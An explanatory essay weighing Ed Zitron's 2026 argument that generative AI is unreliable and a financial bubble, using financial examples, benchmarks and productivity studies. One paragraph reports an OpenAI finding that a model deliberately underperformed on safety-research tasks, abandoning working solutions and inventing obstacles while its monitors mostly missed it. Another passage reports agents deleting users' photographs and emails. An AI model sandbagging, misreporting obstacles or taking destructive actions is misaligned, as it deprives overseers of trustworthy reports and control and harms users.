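# Ed Zitron's July 2026 case that generative AI does not work and is a financial bubble

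## What Ed Zitron said in July 2026 and the terms of the dispute

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or video from patterns it learned in training. Most of the current argument about it concerns large language models, the systems behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that technology companies spend on chips and buildings to run them. Ed Zitron, a technology writer who also heads a public relations firm, thinks most of that money is being wasted. On 2 July 2026 he posted an interview he had given to the business channel CNBC and described it as his "bear case against generative AI". A bear case is an investor's argument that something will lose value. He wrote that the interview also covered OpenAI's finances, the lack of a return on investment, and the idea that the whole boom is "a symptom of the tech industry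 running out of hypergrowth ideas", by which he means ideas that could produce the very fast revenue growth investors came to expect of technology companies.

The hedge fund manager Doug Kass reprinted the post the same day in *Zitron on the Bear Case for AI* (2026), for subscribers to TheStreet Pro, an investors' service. Six days later, IBTimes UK covered the argument for general readers in *'GenAI Doesn't Work'* (2026). Info-Tech, an IT research firm, had already attributed the phrase "doesn't work" to Zitron when it introduced an interview with him in October 2025. The New York Sun's *Cracks in the AI Boom?* reported on 9 July that scepticism had spread beyond "fringe critics" to analysts, investors and executives at the companies building the systems.

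Bloomberg published a second interview on 31 July, after Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had all reported quarterly results in the previous ten days. This time Zitron talked mostly about finances. He argued that the cloud companies are building for "two unprofitable, unsustainable companies", OpenAI and Anthropic, which supply a large share of the cloud companies' growth. The marketing trade site PPC Land (2026) reported that the interview had more than 420,000 views on YouTube by 2 August.

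### Zitron's work and his interest in the subject

Zitron launched his newsletter, *Where's Your Ed At*, in 2020. He also hosts the podcast *Better Offline*, which the think tank CEPR says he makes with iHeartRadio and Cool Zone Media. He runs the public relations firm EZPR and is chief executive of EZ Primary Research, and he appeared on Bloomberg under the latter title. Tommy Craggs profiled him for *Wired*, and *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the profile at length. At the time, the newsletter had more than 80,000 subscribers and the podcast had reached Spotify's top 20 among technology shows. Zitron told Craggs that his attacks on AI had not cost him public relations business.

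In *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast (Bateman and Zitron, 2025), Zitron traced his interest in the subject to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the staff's devotion to Altman struck him as cult-like. He then looked for what AI was earning and found that the large companies would not say. In July 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI could lose $5 billion that year, and from then on losses became his main theme.

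Zitron now also sells writing on that theme. In *AI Had Better Work Out* (2026), he offered subscriptions at $70 a year, $18 a quarter or $7 a month to a weekly newsletter that "dives deep into the finances of the AI bubble". Every thousand annual subscribers therefore bring him $70,000 a year before costs. Two months earlier, *The AI Hater's Manifesto* (2026) gave the quarterly price as $17 and promised issues of usually 10,000 to 18,000 words. He rejects the suggestion that he writes for attention, and in Where's Your Ed At's *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble* he stated: "I don't have any stocks or short positions." By that account he has no short positions, which are bets that a share price will fall, but he still earns subscription income for as long as readers want to hear about the bubble, whether or not it bursts.

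### Four claims

Nick Heer, another critic whom Tsai quotes, finds two themes in Zitron's writing, the economics of AI and its usefulness, and calls him "zealously opposed to the possibility of either". The July interviews and the newsletters around them contain four claims, which need to be tested separately because different evidence bears on each.

Zitron's technical claim is that the models do not work, by which he means that they are unreliable. He told Bateman that language models do "somewhat interesting things in some cases", but that a model generates each answer afresh from probabilities, so a user cannot count on the same result twice or know which result is wrong. He gave the example of a friend, a nuclear safety physicist, who asked ChatGPT how to put out certain chemical fires and several times got advice that would have caused an explosion. In June 2026, in IT Brew's *Ed Zitron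 on AI bubbles, government subsidies, and more*, he said that what the models can do was "basically the same" as a year before, though he allowed that they might be better at coding. He uses "AI" to mean only large language models, so his argument does not cover facial recognition, self-driving cars or most cancer research.

Zitron next claims that firms get no return on the AI they buy, meaning that they gain less from it than it costs them. *AI Doesn't Have ROI* makes this claim in its title, and in an interview with IT Brew he tied it to a change in pricing. By his account, OpenAI and Anthropic moved business customers in the spring of 2026 from flat subscriptions to billing by the token, the small piece of text by which sellers measure model use. Some customers' bills, he said, rose from a couple of hundred dollars per person to between $1,500 and $3,000, and their managers began to ask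 what they were getting. In the same interview, Zitron said both that there is "not really" a return and that no one can measure one. These claims differ, because a firm that cannot measure its return may still have one, or may be losing more than it thinks.

Zitron's financial claim is that OpenAI, Anthropic, and the investors, lenders and cloud companies behind them cannot earn back what they are spending. In *The OpenAI Bubble*, the 15 July issue of his newsletter Where's Your Ed At, he wrote that OpenAI intended to spend $50 billion or more on computing in 2026 and could afford it only because of a $122 billion funding round that had not yet fully closed. If OpenAI stopped paying, he argued, companies that had borrowed to build for it could not make their own debt payments. Tolomia (2026) reported this warning, including its comparison to the 2008 collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers,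 on the business site Quartz in *An AI critic is warning that OpenAI's failure would be the Lehman...*.

Finally, Zitron claims that Big Tech turned to AI because it had no other route to fast growth. The Miami Herald quoted his account, in which ChatGPT's release in November 2022 rescued an industry that "had run out of ideas and was flirting with a prolonged depression". Stock market listings had dried up, interest rates had risen, and companies that had overhired in the pandemic were laying people off. ChatGPT's fast-growing audience then gave the large cloud companies something to show their investors.

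### The financial terms, with an invented company

Much of the dispute over the financial claim comes from people measuring the same business in different ways. For example, a hypothetical company, Fernwood, sells an AI assistant to law firms for $200 per lawyer per month. It had 40,000 users in October, 50,000 in November and 60,000 in December, so its monthly revenue was $8 million, $10 million and $12 million, or $30 million for the quarter.

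| Fernwood, October to December | $ million |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 30 |
| Cost of revenue (computing and support for customers) | 18 |
| Research, marketing and administration | 35 |
| Operating loss | 23 |
| Depreciation, already inside the cost of revenue | 2 |
| Cash used in operations | 21 |
| Capital expenditure (new servers) | 40 |
| Free cash flow | −61 |

*Gross margin* is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. Fernwood keeps $12 million of its $30 million in revenue, a gross margin of 40%. Most of that direct cost is inference, which means running a model to answer users. Training, which means building a model, is counted as research here. Fernwood's *operating loss*, which takes in all operating costs, is $23 million.

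*Free cash flow* is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings. Fernwood paid $40 million for servers at the start of the quarter. Its accountants assume the servers will last five years, so they charge $2 million of the price to each quarter as *depreciation*. No cash leaves the company when it books this charge, so the table adds the $2 million back before subtracting the full price of the servers. The table ignores tax, interest and late-paying customers. If the accountants assumed a life of two and a half years, depreciation would double, the operating loss would grow to $25 million and the gross margin would drop to 33%, but free cash flow would not change.

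Gross margin gets so much attention because it determines whether growth can reduce a company's losses. At a 40% gross margin, each extra dollar of sales leaves Fernwood 40 cents for its other costs, and the company would break even at $87.5 million in quarterly sales if those costs stayed the same. With a negative gross margin, every new customer would increase the loss. Zitron told Bateman in 2025 that he did not think any AI company was profitable on inference alone. Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* argued in June 2026 that OpenAI accounts leaked to Zitron had proved him wrong.

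*Annualised revenue* is revenue from a recent month or quarter scaled up to a year. Fernwood can multiply its fourth-quarter revenue by four and report $120 million, or multiply December's by twelve and report $144 million. The second figure is higher because December's revenue was above the quarter's monthly average, and the gap is wider for companies that are growing faster. Neither figure is the revenue of an actual year. If Fernwood's earlier quarters brought in $9 million, $14 million and $21 million, its revenue for the calendar year was $74 million, about half of the $144 million it could announce in January. Announcing the higher figure is honest as long as readers know what it measures, but they can't tell from it whether December's customers will stay.

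Sales through partners also make revenue harder to compare. Suppose a cloud company sells Fernwood's assistant to its own customers, collects $10 million from them in a quarter, keeps $3 million and passes on $7 million. Fernwood may report either $10 million of revenue and $3 million of cost, or $7 million of revenue. Its profit and cash are the same either way, but its annualised revenue differs by $12 million, so this choice alone can make two companies with identical customers look different in size. Under accounting rules, the choice depends on which company controls the service before the customer receives it, which is often arguable. Zitron has used a similar revenue share to work backwards to OpenAI's revenue. He told Bateman that OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, and he presented the figure he derived from those payments as a minimum.

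Two more terms describe deals between companies. In *circular financing*, a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. An example would be a chip maker buying $40 million of Fernwood's shares and Fernwood using the cash to buy the chip maker's servers. *Contracted backlog* is revenue from signed contracts that the seller has not yet earned. If Fernwood signed a five-year, $500 million contract to rent computing, the provider could list the full amount as backlog, although Fernwood took in $74 million last year.

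A *bubble* is a period when asset prices or investment run far above what later earnings can justify. Investors who value Fernwood at $1.5 billion are paying about 20 times its revenue for the year. If it earns $300 million a year a decade from now, they will have paid roughly a fair price. If it earns $10 million, they will have overpaid. Because the definition depends on future earnings, a large loss today cannot prove a bubble on its own. The industry can also defend its spending with forecasts that no one can yet check. In IT Brew's *'Complete hogwash'*, the interviewer told Zitron that people in the business expected returns around 2030, and he laughed.

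### Which claims depend on which

Bateman asked Zitron whether a person has to think the technology is bad to believe in a bubble, or can see an investment mania around something sound. Zitron called the answer "multifaceted". He said one can "think the tech sucks without hating it" and that language models "on their face are not a bad idea", then turned to their cost, which he put at five to ten times their revenue. Bateman described using ChatGPT to work out whether he and his wife should file their taxes jointly. Zitron called this a better but risky form of search, and added that nothing in it "makes any of the financial side worth it". He never plainly said that one can believe in a bubble without thinking the technology is bad. But he granted that the technology has some use and still argued that there is a bubble, and that argument does not depend on the technical claim, even if he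 believes both.

If the models were useless, buyers would eventually stop paying and the suppliers could not recover their costs. But suppliers may still fail to recover their costs even if the models are useful. Suppose a law firm gains $300 worth of a lawyer's time each month from a $200 Fernwood subscription. The firm gets a good return, but Fernwood's running costs are about $353 per user per month. A price that covered those costs would turn the firm's gain into a loss, so the firm's return depends on Fernwood charging less than it spends.

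This is where Zitron's case is hardest to dismiss. He regards today's prices as a subsidy and told Bateman to expect a "subprime AI crisis" when the model companies have to charge what the service costs. The usual business reply is that costs per user fall. At $200 a month, Fernwood would cover its costs with about 146,000 users instead of 50,000, or with 83,000 if the cost of serving each one halved. Both figures assume that it can hold its research budget flat while it grows, which may not be possible for a company racing to train the next model. Zitron told Bateman that inference was underpriced and not getting cheaper. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* argued in April 2026 that costs are falling and that businesses plainly do use AI.

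The claim about motive is separate from the rest of Zitron's case, because a company with no other ideas can still make a good investment. If returns turn out to be poor, the motive would help explain why managers kept spending, but it is not evidence that returns are poor. The claim could also be wrong even if the rest of the case is right. Luu disputes it in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, a review of Zitron's forecasts, by pointing to how fast the companies' revenue and profit have grown.

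The Argument held that there are only two ways left to argue in 2026 that AI is a bubble. One is to show that AI companies would go bankrupt even if they kept their present customers, because the build-out is too large. The other is to show that present use is a fad, and only this argument needs the models to be bad or the buyers to be fooled. The magazine complained that Zitron hinted at both arguments without making either. That was a fair criticism of much of his writing in the spring, but in the Bloomberg interview he did take up the first, arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic would have to grow to an implausible size to pay for the planned data centres.

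## Whether the models work

Zitron uses language models now and then, and sometimes they help him. In his August 2026 essay *The AI Hater's Manifesto*, he described asking one to install a modification for the video game Minecraft. The model installed it, then broke several other things when he asked it to make a game controller work with the menus. Another time he spent half an hour getting a model to fix an add-on for his son. Three or four times he pasted in a crash log, asked what was wrong and got an answer. He acknowledged that language models can speed up small tasks, as long as the user can keep track of what the model is doing. He would not give one his personal data or anything "mission critical", or trust software that one had built.

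Zitron concedes that generative AI has some uses. When he says it "doesn't work," he means that nobody can rely on the output, that the models cannot do jobs that need the same result every time, that "agents" fall far short of their marketing, and that the models have hardly improved. Heer, the critic whom Tsai quotes, takes Zitron's default position to be that AI has little use. The *Manifesto* mostly supports that reading, since every use Zitron concedes in it is small.

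Zitron sets a very high standard for reliability. In the *Manifesto*, he wrote that the models "cannot be trusted, even in things that they mostly get right", because they do not get them right every time. Earlier in 2026, in *I Will Never Respect A Website*, he called mistakes of any kind "unforgivable" and predicted that models will always hallucinate, or present false statements as fact. He contrasted them with the first iPhone, which took worse pictures than later iPhones but took one every time its owner pressed the button.

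The same essay attacks the word "agent", which means a system in which a model takes a series of actions, such as opening files, running programs and sending messages, with little or no human help between them. Zitron calls the term "an intentional act of deception". He gives the example of an IBM executive whose agents read his calendar and draft ten things he should know before each client meeting, which Zitron considers a chatbot summarising documents. He also cites the technology reporter Alex Heath, who dictates ideas to Claude, lets it write a first draft and then revises with it for up to half an hour. By his own estimate, which he gave to *Wired*, Heath spends 30 to 40% less time writing. Zitron answered that Heath still has to check the quotes, the transcripts and the calendar. He said the whole routine sounds like more work than writing, but this is a guess based on a magazine account.

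### Getting the same result every time

Zitron complains that a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Talking with Bateman in November 2025, he guessed that a model doing a task 900 times might get it wrong 10, 100 or 300 times.

Different answers to the same question can all be correct, because a model can word the right answer in many ways. Consistency also doesn't guarantee correctness, since a faulty calculator can keep giving the same wrong sum. Businesses that need identical results usually need them from a fixed procedure, such as a payroll calculation. A model can write the payroll program once, and after someone has tested it, the program runs the same way every month without the model. Zitron's objection applies in full when the model has to handle each new case itself, as when it answers a customer, reads a contract or takes an order.

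Zitron gave an example of that in *Pop Culture* in July 2024, reporting that staff had to step in on 14% of the orders taken by AI at the burger chain Wendy's and 10% at White Castle. (McDonald's had dropped its own ordering system by then, but he noted that it did not use generative AI.) He presented these figures as failures, but they also mean that about nine orders in ten went through without help. That may be tolerable at a drive-through, where an employee can take over and the worst outcome is usually a wrong order, but the same rate would be unacceptable in a pharmacy. In December 2024, *Godot Isn't Making it* concluded that hallucination makes the technology a "non-starter" for a great many business tasks. How many tasks it rules out depends on whether a person or a system catches the mistakes before they do harm.

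### How errors add up over a long task

Much of the case against agents rests on how errors compound over many steps. Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right 99% of the time, its mistakes are independent of one another, and one wrong step ruins the job. Its chance of getting through 100 steps is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%. At the lowest error rate in Zitron's guess, ten in nine hundred, the chance is about 33%. A model can therefore look nearly perfect on single questions and still fail at most long jobs. This fits Zitron's remark that models "begin to fall apart" when people give them something more complicated.

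The reply is that nobody has to leave the errors in place. If a check after each step catches nine errors in ten and the agent corrects them, only one step in a thousand goes wrong, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises to about 90%. In general, with an error rate *e* per step, a share *c* of errors caught and corrected, and *n* steps, the chance of success is (1 − *e*(1 − *c*))ⁿ. Here is what that gives for an agent that is right 99% of the time:

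| Steps in the job | No checking | 9 errors in 10 corrected | 99 errors in 100 corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

A job ten times as long needs about a tenth as many surviving errors per step to have the same chance of success. Zitron is right that longer jobs are harder to complete, but there is no fixed limit on their length, because better models make fewer errors (lower *e*) and better checks catch more of them (higher *c*).

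Real work can go better or worse than these assumptions imply. Many wrong steps are harmless. An agent that opens the wrong file can close it and open the right one. But mistakes also come in clusters. If the model misreads the assignment, it can carry out every later step correctly and still produce something useless. A second copy of the same model, used as a checker, may misread the assignment in the same way. Checks also raise false alarms, which take time to dismiss.

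### Where checking is cheap

Software is the best case for the models because programmers write tests, small programs that run new code and compare its output with the right answer. A computer can run thousands of them in minutes. Luu pointed out in 2024 that a model could already write code "halfway decently" if someone ran it in a loop until the code compiled and passed its tests. Zitron was arguing at about the same time that hallucinations would not become rarer and so limited what models could do. The loop overcame this limit without a better model, and coding agents now use it routinely.

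Luu's own example from 2026 is a regex engine, the part of a program that searches text for patterns. He spent a few minutes of his own time getting agents to build a new one and use it to speed up a widely used search tool for the searches that a coding agent was running on his machine. He thinks hiring people with the expertise to do this would once have cost at least a million dollars. He describes the result only briefly, but it is easy to measure speed and to check whether two search tools find the same lines.

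Tests cover only what their author thought of, so code can pass them all and still have a security hole or be hard to maintain. Formal proof is a stricter check. A mathematician or a model writes a proof in a language such as Lean, and a computer checks every step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. People still have to confirm that the theorem in the file is the one they care about, but they do not have to trust the proof's author.

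Most questions people ask a chatbot come with no such check. Bateman told Zitron that he used ChatGPT to prepare for doctors' appointments so that he relied less on someone who knew far more than he did. Zitron granted that this might lead to better questions, but he worried about patients who read a reassuring answer, take a supplement and never go to the doctor. He said readers of an ordinary web page can at least see that the Mayo Clinic or an accountant wrote it. Bateman answered that ChatGPT gives citations too. Those help the people who open them, but opening them all takes much of the time the chatbot was supposed to save.

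Luu had a milder version of this problem when he asked ChatGPT and Claude to check the facts in his review of Zitron. Both found small errors. ChatGPT found every error that Claude did and some others, but it also flagged things that were not errors, including jokes. Luu knew the material well enough to discard the false alarms. He added that such checks had been nearly useless to him a year earlier but were now "halfway decent".

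### Four statements that the models had stopped improving

In March 2024 Zitron wrote in *Have We Reached Peak AI?* that progress had "unquestionably slowed", and that AI could do "not that much, and not much more in the future". He had some evidence that AI could not yet do much. The best-known model, OpenAI's GPT-4, was a year old, and OpenAI had admitted that the model might be getting worse at some tasks. He also cited a Boston Consulting Group study in which consultants did 23% worse on business problems with GPT-4 than others did without it. But his forecast that AI would not do much more in the future was wrong. In April 2026 The Argument judged that by almost every metric AI had progressed much faster from 2024 to 2026 than in the two years before. Its writer, who tests agents regularly, listed some of the jobs Claude now gets, such as reproducing academic papers, putting coding projects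 online, and working out which books in a series the school library lacks and where to buy them cheaply.

In July 2024 Zitron wrote in *Pop Culture* that generative AI "is peaking, if it hasn't already peaked", and that it was not getting much more efficient. His main reason was that developers had improved the models by training them on ever more text, and the supply of good human writing was running out. He cited research that each equal gain needs exponentially more data. He missed that training does not have to depend on new human writing. A developer can give a model problems that a program can score, let it make many attempts, and use the scores to strengthen whatever led to the successful ones. Luu, who does not work in machine learning, says he thought of several ways to produce training data like this within minutes of hearing the idea. The first prominent result came two months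 after Zitron's essay, when OpenAI reported in *Introducing OpenAI o1-preview* (September 2024) that its new "reasoning" model solved 83% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for its standard model, GPT-4o. On efficiency, The Argument put the cost of GPT-4-level output in 2026 at about a thousandth of what it was when GPT-4 came out.

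In December 2024, Zitron wrote that generative AI's products had "effectively been trapped in amber for over a year". He mentioned o1 but dismissed it. Again, he had real reporting to support him. Bloomberg had found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all struggling to build better models, and that OpenAI's next large model had disappointed the company. He was also right about the agents of the time. Anthropic had just shown a model operating a web browser and had described the results as slow and full of mistakes. But he treated the problems with one method of improving models as proof that there was no other. Within a year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025), an OpenAI system had solved all 12 problems at that contest, where the best human team solved 11.

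Luu quotes Zitron as saying in January 2026 that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". But on 4 January the programmer Simon Willison (2026) had written that two new models, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, felt like an "inflection point" at which many much harder coding problems became solvable. This was one experienced user's impression, but the programming contest fell within the same twelve months. In November, in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) counted three such jumps over the past year.

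Luu points out that Zitron's statements, taken literally and put together, imply that the models of August 2026 are no better than those of December 2023. He allows that people speak loosely, and that "no change in a year" can mean a small change. In June, Zitron conceded that models might be better at coding, and in the *Manifesto* he wrote that they can do "more" than they used to, putting the word in quotation marks himself. He then imagined what they would do in another year and answered, "the same thing, I guess?"

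### Mathematics and coding in autumn 2026

Less than three months later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The conjecture, which dates from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. He steered the approach at first, but said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

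The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) records that the Lean community certified it the next day, after several independent checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein then confirmed both the original and a 76,000-line version. Nobody had to trust Claude to avoid mistakes along the way, because Lean would accept only a proof without any. Three days after the first release, Anthropic and then OpenAI published AI-written proofs, with Lean versions, of a conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. Willison quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who compared the new view of mathematics to Galileo's first look at the stars through a telescope.

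Mathematics without the machine check went less smoothly. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three of them over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Three withdrawals in 722 is a low rate, but readers have to look for mistakes by hand in the manuscripts without such code.

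Zitron complained in December 2024 that benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, were getting easier to game, and for everyday programming he had a point. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) recounts that OpenAI gave up on that popular coding benchmark in February. Models had seen some of its problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), from the coding company Cognition, describes a newer, harder benchmark that grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them, which takes more than passing tests. The top score on it in Anthropic's comparison, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), was 49.1%, by Anthropic's own Fable 5.2.

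A machine that fails half the time is broken by Zitron's standard. A maintainer might disagree, because maintainers also review changes from human contributors and reject many of them. At 49.1%, if repeated attempts were independent, a maintainer would review about two attempts for every one worth keeping. That is worthwhile when review takes ten minutes and writing the change takes a day, but not when review takes nearly as long as the writing or the reviewer cannot tell good work from bad.

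METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task an agent can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The tasks are mostly in software. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) put the best model at about 50 minutes and found that this length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. As of December 2026, the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But a 50% success rate is low for anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, and at 80% the 2025 task lengths were only about a fifth as long. Luu has no doubt that models have improved a great deal, but he doesn't think METR's measure is meaningful at all and prefers to rely on his own experience of using them.

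### Failures in the same months

Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about voting logistics. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026) reported that 14% of the answers given in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in ten for ChatGPT, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in three for Claude. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used Claude's developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

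The company whose model helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November had a chatbot that got a third of these voting questions wrong in October. The two results are compatible because election rules vary by place and change between elections, a model may have been trained on last year's rules, and no program checks the answer and rejects it if it's wrong before the voter sees it. If errors were independent, a voter who asked an average chatbot in the test three questions would have a 36% chance of getting at least one bad answer. A person who has to ask when registration closes would have trouble noticing a wrong date.

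Agents can do damage that a wrong answer cannot. In the *Manifesto*, Zitron linked to reports of Claude deleting personal photographs and of an agent called OpenClaw deleting the emails of a security researcher at Meta. Two incidents are too few to show how often this happens, but they show a limit of the arithmetic above. It assumes that someone can correct an error after catching it, which isn't possible when an agent deletes photographs that have no backup.

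In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 16% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as making AI more capable, but about 10% on matched tasks framed as safety research. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap, so the newer model was less dependable in this respect. The monitoring systems that should have caught the behaviour mostly missed it, so the share of errors caught on these tasks was far below nine in ten.

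### Which meanings of "doesn't work" hold up

The models have improved, and the claim that they have stood still was already false in December 2024, when o1 had been public for three months. A model also doesn't have to be right every time for people to rely on its output, as long as they can check it. They can do this for a large part of programming with a good set of tests, and for some of mathematics with the proof checker Lean.

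Zitron's warning holds for a chatbot that answers questions about medicine, tax or voting for someone who will act on the answers without checking them. It also holds for an agent that can delete files, send money or write to customers when nobody has limited its actions or kept a way to undo them. His mockery of the marketing is fair when a seller says an agent can work unsupervised. On FrontierCode, even the best model's work still needs review by a maintainer, who will reject half of it.

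Zitron's rule that any mistake is unforgivable doesn't help distinguish these cases, because it would also rule out doctors and accountants. Bateman made this point by borrowing Joe Biden's line asking people to compare him to the alternative, not the Almighty. For a voter, the alternative to a chatbot is the local election office's website, which is free and answers the question directly, so a 14% error rate makes the chatbot the worse choice. For Luu's search tool, the alternative would have cost a million dollars or more by his estimate, and he could test the result on his own machine.

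## Whether companies that use AI gain from it

Zitron argues against buying AI because, as he wrote in *Revenge of The Business Idiot*, not one company has been able to say, from its actual bottom line, "I spent this much money and got this in return". Companies do report hours saved, but he wants them to show the financial return. He points to the payments company Klarna, which estimated that ChatGPT would improve its 2024 profit by $40 million. By his account, Klarna never explained the figure, and it later hired people back after customers complained about the chatbots that had replaced staff.

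Zitron argues that executives approve the spending because they do so little of the work themselves that they cannot tell a convincing imitation of it from the real thing. Zitron says that an engineer will tell a manager when a deadline is impossible, but a chatbot will agree to it and produce a prototype. He quotes Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, who thinks chief executives are especially likely to overrate AI because they are far from "the last mile of work".

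That may well describe some buyers, but people who don't understand a product can still profit from it. Finding out whether they do requires evidence about the firms. People can use a tool without working faster, and they can work faster without their employer earning more. There is plenty of evidence on how much people use AI, decent evidence on whether it speeds up their work, and poor evidence on whether it raises profits.

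### Who uses it

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In August 2026, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. A year earlier, the shares were 45%, 23% and 10%, according to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*.

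The Census figure is lower partly because it counts every business once, so a plumbing firm with three employees has the same weight as a bank. Gallup counts workers, and most of a bank's employees could use AI a few times a year without changing the Census count. Neither figure shows much about how heavily people use AI. Gallup's 53% includes someone who has asked a chatbot to reword three emails since January. Daily use is a better indicator, and it ranges from 44% in technology and 29% in finance to between 8% and 17% in most other industries.

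Zitron would answer that bosses bully people into using AI, and some bosses do push their staff hard to use it. But only 26% of employees told Gallup that their organisation had communicated a clear plan for AI, so much of the use has probably spread without such a plan.

### Whether it speeds up the work

In May 2026, 65% of employees in organisations that had adopted AI told Gallup that it had helped their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organisation works. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reported that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most see no change in collaboration or mental effort. People who use AI for coding and automation report the largest gains, according to Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*.

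Comparing AI users with non-users cannot settle whether AI helps, because the two groups differ in other ways. Jones (2026) pointed out in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* that AI users are more likely to hold good jobs already. An experiment by METR, the research group whose estimates of task length came up earlier, showed that users' own impressions can also be badly wrong.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (July 2025), METR asked 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

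Critics objected that the trial had only 16 people, that most of them had little practice with the coding tool they used, and that experts on a familiar project have the least to gain from help. METR itself warned against applying the result to other programmers or later tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) describes METR's attempt to repeat the experiment with newer tools. Programmers from the original group now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because some programmers refused to join a study that would make them work without AI, and others held back the tasks where they most wanted it. The 19% slowdown was measured in early 2025 and is out of date as a description of coding agents. The gap between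 how fast the programmers felt they worked and how fast they actually worked is still a good reason to discount surveys.

Larger experiments have mostly found gains. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. The trials included 4,867 developers, some of whom were randomly chosen to get an assistant that suggests code. Developers who used it completed about 26% more tasks. The estimate is imprecise, and the researchers measured tasks by counting submitted code changes, which vary in size.

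*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant to different teams at different times. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. New agents gained about twice that, while the most experienced gained little speed and lost a little quality. At the average gain, a company with a fixed number of customer problems could handle them in 13% fewer hours (1 − 1/1.15). Because this work is easy to count, the company could then compare the wages saved with the price of the assistant, which is close to the calculation Zitron asks for.

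Most office work is harder to count. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 firms for six months after a random selection of them got an AI assistant for email, documents and meetings. Those who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email by the second half of the study. It found no change in the amount or kind of other work people did.

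*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations with government records of their pay and hours. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, but over two years the records showed no effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations. The data were precise enough to rule out an average effect above 1%. These workers had chatbots from 2023 and 2024, so the study does not measure the effects of the agents available in 2026.

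### Whether profits rise

The best-known figure on profit comes from a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) reported that 37% of respondents said AI had contributed positively to their organisation's EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes, which is close to operating profit). The share was 39% in McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025* (2025), but a two-point difference is too small to mean anything in surveys of this size. About 6% of respondents in 2026, the same share as in the 2025 report, credited AI with at least 5% of EBIT and called its effect significant.

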